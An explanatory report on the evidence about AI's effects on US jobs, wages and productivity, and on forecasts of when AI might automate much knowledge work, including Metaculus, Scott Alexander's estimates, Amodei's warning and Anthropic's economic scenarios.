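Announced layoffs are small compared with ordinary turnover. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reported fewer than 200,000 new claims for unemployment benefits a week in September 2026, a very low number. Even at that rate, Americans would file about 10 million claims a year. When a company announces 10,000 job cuts, the cuts make headlines but equal only about 5 percent of one week's claims.

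Announcements may also miss most of the effect. Human resources executives say that AI's impact is clearer when employers merge roles or avoid hiring, and companies rarely announce either. In Census Bureau surveys, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has had any effect on their employment, and as many of those report gains as losses.

Claims for unemployment benefits are a better source because they record people who have lost a job. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use them in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* to follow job losses related to AI in California. The same group has found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, which is a partial exception to the finding that the effect comes only through hiring. But California has unusually many technology companies, and benefit claims leave out graduates who have never had a job.

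### Pay

If AI makes workers easier to replace, employers may hold down their pay before cutting their jobs. Edlich and Slok found signs of this in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a July 2026 study for the investment firm Apollo. They compared pay from 2015 to 2025 in 321 occupations, sorted by how much people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in the occupations with high Claude use than in the others, but the study detected no effect on employment. They estimate that the slower wage growth costs 5.8 million workers a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

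Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in September, so a slump in one or two of them for unrelated reasons could produce much of the result. Edlich and Slok also found a fall of 24.3 percent for service workers and no significant effect for top earners. The figure for service workers is especially fragile because they can come from only a handful of occupations.

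Other evidence doesn't show a clear fall in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations. The investment company Vanguard found that wages and jobs grew faster in the most exposed occupations over two years, according to a December 2025 article republished by Human Progress.

When firms stop hiring young people, average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. If a department has nine experienced employees on $100,000 and one new graduate on $50,000, and the graduate leaves and isn't replaced, average pay rises from $95,000 to $100,000. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm. Their base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Starting salaries for young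 workers showed no clear relationship with exposure. These figures exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

Pay growth is weak across the economy, not only in exposed occupations. By July 2026, wages were no longer growing faster than prices, and workers were quitting about as rarely as in the mid-2010s, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). An investment strategist at JPMorgan told Axios that workers in software, graphic design and call centres had become more anxious to keep their jobs and were asking for less. Such caution could hold down pay even where AI does little of the work, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of a generally weak labour market.

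### Productivity

US productivity is growing by more than 2 percent a year, which Brynjolfsson calls the best sustained stretch since the boom of the late 1990s. He believes the gains from earlier investment in AI are starting to appear. But Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

By the estimate Nordqvist reported, AI saves 2.2 percent of working hours. If workers had used all of that time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's launch. That is a rough upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower because some people take the saved time as a break or spend it on work of little value. AI could therefore explain part of the recent growth, but most of it must come from something else.

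Experiments in single workplaces show larger gains. In a call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent among the least skilled, according to SIEPR. The most skilled worked no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. AI helps beginners most, which may be one reason employers are hiring fewer of them. If each beginner can handle 30 percent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the call centre needs 23 percent fewer beginners.

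### Slow firms or limited AI?

Small effects on total employment, like the low use of AI, fit both slow reorganisation and AI that can't yet do whole jobs. The two explanations differ in what should happen at the firms that use AI most, to experienced workers, and after a much better model comes out:

| | If firms are slow | If AI can't yet do the jobs | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI heavily | Need far fewer staff than others | Keep most of their staff | Employment grew 10% in the two years after adoption |
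| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Affected about as much as young ones | Affected much less | Employment up about 10% at ages 35 to 49 |
| After a much better model | Little change at first | Faster change within months | Gap for young workers kept widening at a similar pace |

The first result, which SIEPR cites from Ramp's research on its own customers, suggests that even firms that have adopted AI still need their staff. Another possible explanation is that growing firms are more likely to buy AI. A large Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records, found changes in people's tasks but none in their employment, hours or earnings. Their paper dates from 2025, before the best agents were released.

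If AI is the cause, the difference between age groups also suggests that AI's abilities are limited. Firms that hadn't yet worked out how to use AI would keep hiring both beginners and experienced people, while firms that used it only for simple tasks, because it couldn't reliably do more, would mainly hire fewer beginners. But firms may find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss a senior employee, even if AI could do both jobs.

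The timing suggests otherwise. The gap for young workers widened by an average of about half a percentage point a month until July 2025, and by slightly less over the following 11 months. Agents became much more useful midway through those 11 months, yet the gap didn't widen any faster. This is consistent with firms reorganising slowly, but also with a cause unrelated to AI. June 2026 may also be too early to see the effect of the new agents, since many firms plan their graduate hiring a year ahead.

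Researchers can't yet separate the explanations with these data, mainly because the data don't show which firms use AI. ADP removes its customers' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to compare states. In the states where Claude use is highest relative to the size of the workforce, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent, and it fell least where Claude use is lowest. That is some evidence that AI contributes to the gap, but a state can use little AI either because its firms are slow to adopt it or because fewer of its jobs suit it. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to follow similar firms, only some of which had handed a whole kind of work over to AI, and compare how many people each still hired to do that work.

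## When do the forecasts put the effect on employment?

If AI becomes able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs in 2028, Scott Alexander's estimates give a 50 percent chance that it will be doing half of them by 2038. Forecasters on Metaculus expect total US employment to be almost unchanged in 2030 and 4 percent lower in 2035. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent by 2030, but that would require much faster progress and adoption than the Metaculus forecasters expect.

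### Adding a lag to a capability date

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the diffusion gap a 25 percent chance of lasting less than three years and a 50 percent chance of lasting less than ten. If the capability came in 2028, there would be a 25 percent chance of AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2038. If it came in 2034, Alexander's median forecast, those dates would be 2037 and 2044.

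Alexander gives no 75 percent figure for the gap because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. His median gap is ten years, but he expects AI to take only four to surpass the greatest geniuses, so in most of the futures he considers, AI becomes superhuman before firms finish adopting human-level AI.

These are dates for AI's work, not for job losses, which could come earlier or later.

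### Allowing for uncertainty about both

The capability date is also uncertain, with Alexander's odds at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Suppose that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when the capability arrives. The chance of an early capability date and a short gap is then the product of their separate chances:

- Capability by the end of 2027 and a gap of less than three years: 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16. AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030.
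- Capability by the end of 2034 and a gap of less than ten years: 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. AI would be doing half by the end of 2044.

Both results are lower bounds, because other combinations lead to the same dates. For example, AI would also be doing half of the jobs by 2030 if the capability came in 2028 and the gap lasted only a year.

Alexander's estimates also imply that AI has at most a 31 percent chance of reaching the halfway point by 2030. It can't do so if the capability comes after 2034, which has a 50 percent chance, or if the capability comes between 2028 and 2034 and the gap lasts at least three years, which has a 19 percent chance (0.25 × 0.75).

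| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% | 31% |
| 2037 | 19% | 44% |
| 2044 | 25% | 63% |

The probability for 2030 is likely near the bottom of its range. Spreading Alexander's probabilities evenly over the years between his dates gives a chance of about 8 percent by 2030, 23 percent by 2037 and at least 32 percent by 2044.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. AI that reached the threshold by 2027 would probably have got there by speeding up its own development, and it might soon be able to handle much of its own installation. An early capability date would then tend to be followed by a short gap. If the date and the gap were perfectly linked in this way, the chance of reaching the halfway point would be at least 25 percent by 2030 and at least 50 percent by 2044.

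Early dates could instead come with long gaps, which could put the chance for 2030 below 1 in 16. If AI reached the threshold in 2027, most firms would barely have begun to reorganise, whereas by 2040 they would have had many years of practice with weaker systems, and AI might already be doing a third of the work. For the earliest dates, however, the tendency towards short gaps seems stronger, because a gap of less than three years is hard to imagine unless AI does most of the installation.

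In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs in 2031 and has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. That is earlier than the probabilities above might suggest. If the capability date and the gap between capability and automation are independent, those probabilities imply at least a 56 percent chance that AI will not have automated even half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2037.

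Both can be right. The most likely date is where the probability peaks, whereas the median has half of the probability on either side. AI can't reach the threshold before today, but it could take until 2060 or later, and this long tail of late dates makes the median later than the peak. In Alexander's story, AI progress and adoption are also both fairly fast, as they would be if they were linked.

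### Whether the causes of delay add up

Adding separate estimates for chips, reorganisation and regulation would usually make the lag too long.

Delays add up when one has to end before the next can begin. Firms can't reorganise around a model they haven't been able to try. If an AI company holds a model back for six months and firms then need six years to reorganise, the total delay is six and a half years.

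Other delays run at the same time. Chipmakers can build more capacity while firms redesign their procedures, so if the chipmakers take two years and the firms take six, the total delay is six years, not eight.

Delays can also overlap when two causes create the same obstacle. An accountancy firm may have a person check every audit that AI prepares, both because the law requires a licensed auditor's signature and because AI makes mistakes. The law adds to the delay only once AI is so reliable that the firm would otherwise stop checking.

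Suppose that release takes six months, and that after it the chip shortage lasts two years, legal barriers four and reorganisation six. If the last three run at the same time, the lag is

0.5 + max(2, 4, 6) = 6.5 years

although the four delays add up to 12.5. Ending the chip shortage would save no time at all. Halving the time for reorganisation would save only two years, because the legal barriers would then take longest. In practice the delays also affect each other. A chip shortage makes AI more expensive, for instance, so some firms would start to reorganise later.

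Unmet demand doesn't slow the spread of AI, so where it postpones job losses, that delay comes on top of the deployment lag.

Alexander's gap already includes the time needed to release the AI, overcome regulation and train it for particular uses. His capability dates already allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028. Adding more years for these causes would count them twice.

### Dario Amodei's warning

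In the best-known warning about jobs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The interview took place in May 2025, so that means between May 2026 and May 2030.

US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. About 10 million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach 10 percent, and about 27 million more for it to reach 20 percent.

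The loss of entry-level jobs alone probably couldn't raise unemployment to 10 percent. In the ADP payroll data, workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations held about 4 percent of all jobs. If half of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by about two percentage points. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but unemployment would still reach 10 percent only if AI also put many experienced employees out of work.

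Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was describing a gentler outcome, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. That would keep everyone employed only if customers bought about ten times as much. In June he was pessimistic again, saying that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

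In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. One of his reasons was that there was no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Claude handled every task. He conceded that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard economic models would allow for far more extreme outcomes.

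### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy at the start of 2030. Anthropic published the paper, and McCrory is a co-author. Its model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers, and in the model AI directly affects only this group.

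The model works in four steps:

1. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use AI for those tasks. The result is the share of the economy's work done with AI. In mid-2026 this was about 1.4 percent (0.14 × 0.10).
2. AI makes this work more productive. It does part of the work alone and helps a person with the rest.
3. Automation reduces the demand for cognitive workers, while a richer economy needs more electricians, nurses' aides and other workers whom AI doesn't replace.
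4. People who lose cognitive jobs look for new ones, often in an unfamiliar occupation. Unemployment rises if they lose jobs faster than they find them.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
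| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

At today's employment levels, cognitive jobs would fall by about 500,000 in the modest scenario, 4 million in the substantial one and 22 million in the extreme one.

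In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in nearly half of all cognitive work, which is close to the end of Alexander's diffusion gap, but cognitive employment falls by only about a fifth. The model assumes that tasks complement each other, so when AI makes some of them cheap, firms need more of the others, many of which people still do. If the model is roughly right, fewer than half of knowledge workers will have lost their jobs by the time AI does half of knowledge work.

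AI's abilities and its use also grow together in this scenario. By 2030, AI can affect about 80 percent of cognitive work and people use it for 60 percent of that, or about 48 percent of the total. By this measure, AI would almost reach the halfway point before it could do 90 percent of the work, so there would be hardly any gap between the two. The comparison is loose because Alexander counts whole jobs, but it shows why adding a fixed lag to a capability date can date the effect on employment too late.

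Unemployment in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay for cognitive work and the level that would balance supply and demand closes each year. If pay adjusted at once, it would be more than 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, it would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent would be unemployed. The same AI could therefore cause mass unemployment or a steep fall in pay, so a forecast of unemployment alone can miss much of the harm.

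How easily people can change occupation also matters. In the 2010s, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations. The substantial and extreme scenarios assume that such moves become much harder, because many people would be looking at the same time for jobs that other employers hadn't yet created.

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. McCrory told Axios that there was no "inexorable march" towards any of them (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the small effects on employment so far are consistent with all three.

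The model leaves out government policy, recessions and advances in robotics. It also leaves out the further job losses that could follow when people who lose their jobs spend less, so unemployment could be higher than the table shows. Economists who commented on a draft disagreed about the scenarios, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

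Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down 4.2 percent and unemployment at 4.6 percent. The public, too, seems to expect a deployment lag, since the typical respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight tasks by 2030 but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do.

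### Forecasts of total employment

The median forecasts on Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub are that US employment will be 1 percent above its recent level in 2027, 0.5 percent below that level in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035.

A 4 percent fall is about 6.6 million jobs at present employment. The shortfall compared with a future without AI would be larger, because the labour force is growing. Korinek and colleagues assume it grows by 0.33 percent a year. At that rate, employment would otherwise be about 3 percent higher in 2035, so the shortfall would be roughly 7 percent. AI would not necessarily account for all of it.

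After the same adjustment, the Metaculus forecast for 2030 puts employment about 2 percent below where normal growth would take it. That is much closer to the shortfall in Anthropic's substantial scenario (about 0.8 percent) than to the one in its extreme scenario (about 8.4 percent).

Forecasters also expect the average working week to be about two hours shorter by 2035. If it fell from 38 hours to 36 while employment fell by 4 percent, total hours worked would fall by about 9 percent. Much of that reduction would come from shorter hours rather than job losses. Forecasters expect median pay to grow, but also expect the unemployment rate of new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035.

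One forecaster explains why the losses might come mainly after 2030. Until then, they expect many jobs to still need a person for some essential part, and cheaper services to create new demand. By 2035, they expect AI to have improved so much that it outweighs both effects. Averaging over all the outcomes they consider possible, they expect mass unemployment, though they also think a public backlash could lead to a pause in AI development. The group whose median forecast is 4 percent therefore includes people who expect much worse.

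Forecasts for individual occupations depend on more than exposure to AI. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected employment to fall by 12.7 percent for lawyers and law clerks and by 4.5 percent for software developers, and to grow by 13.2 percent for registered nurses. The forecast for lawyers is surprising because the law protects them more than almost any other workers. One forecaster disagreed with it for that reason, arguing that lawyers' political influence could make them one of the first professions to win complete protection from AI.

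These forecasts predict employment, while BCG estimates how many jobs are vulnerable to elimination (10 to 15 percent of US jobs within four to five years). Someone who loses a vulnerable job and finds another still counts as employed.

### The survey date of 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives a much later date. In its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of "full automation of labor" by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

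This date is a forecast of capability, not employment. Grace and colleagues defined full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, wrongly describe this definition as requiring economic deployment. The definition also includes physical occupations such as surgery and truck driving, so it is much broader than computer-based work.

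The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 percent date was 2047. The two dates should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Thinking about particular occupations first may have made respondents more cautious, or some may have counted adoption despite the instructions. We therefore can't treat the 69 years as an estimate of the deployment lag.

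Other details of the wording also changed the answers. The 50 percent date for machines doing every task was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have a given chance of doing so, and 34 years away when they asked for the chance by a given year. The date for full automation of labour was also 48 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. These estimates are unstable and were made before useful agents existed, so they are weak evidence about when office jobs will disappear.

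### Three views of the future of work

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, divides the debate into three camps:

- **The alarmed** expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. They include Amodei, Suleyman and the economist Anton Korinek.
- **The patient** expect AI to replace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or longer. They don't expect demand for human labour to collapse in the next 10 to 15 years. They include Narayanan, Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu.
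- **The excited** expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan think markets will bring this about. David Autor thinks it is possible if society uses AI well, but doesn't forecast it.

The alarmed camp disagrees with the patient camp mainly about how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and how quickly firms will adopt it, and with the excited camp mainly about whether new jobs will appear fast enough. A person can agree with different camps on different questions. For example, Alexander's median capability date of 2034 is close to what the alarmed camp expects, but his ten-year gap is closer to the patient view. The Metaculus median is also closer to the patient view, at least until 2035.

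Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 could both be right. This would require a 15-year lag, which is well within Alexander's range.

People can also write scenarios that they don't expect to happen. McCrory expects no noticeable effect on unemployment by July 2027, yet helped write a scenario in which unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by January 2030. Such a scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, so it can be sound even if those assumptions never come true.

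| Source | Kind of forecast | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCrory | Prediction | AI causes no noticeable rise in unemployment | By July 2027 |
| Metaculus | Prediction | US employment falls by 0.5%, then by 4% | 2030, 2035 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Prediction about AI's work, not employment | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 25 to 63% chance by 2044, if the date and gap are independent |
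| Astral Codex Ten, with capability fixed in 2028 | Conditional | The same | 25% by 2031, 50% by 2038 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Conditional scenarios | Unemployment of 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9% | January 2030 |
| Amodei | Warning, with no stated probability | Unemployment of 10 to 20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues | Prediction about capability | AI can do every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

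Amodei's warning is the hardest to judge because he said only that this could happen, and he might have meant a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent one. Low unemployment in May 2030 would be strong evidence against a 60 percent chance but very weak evidence against a 5 percent one.
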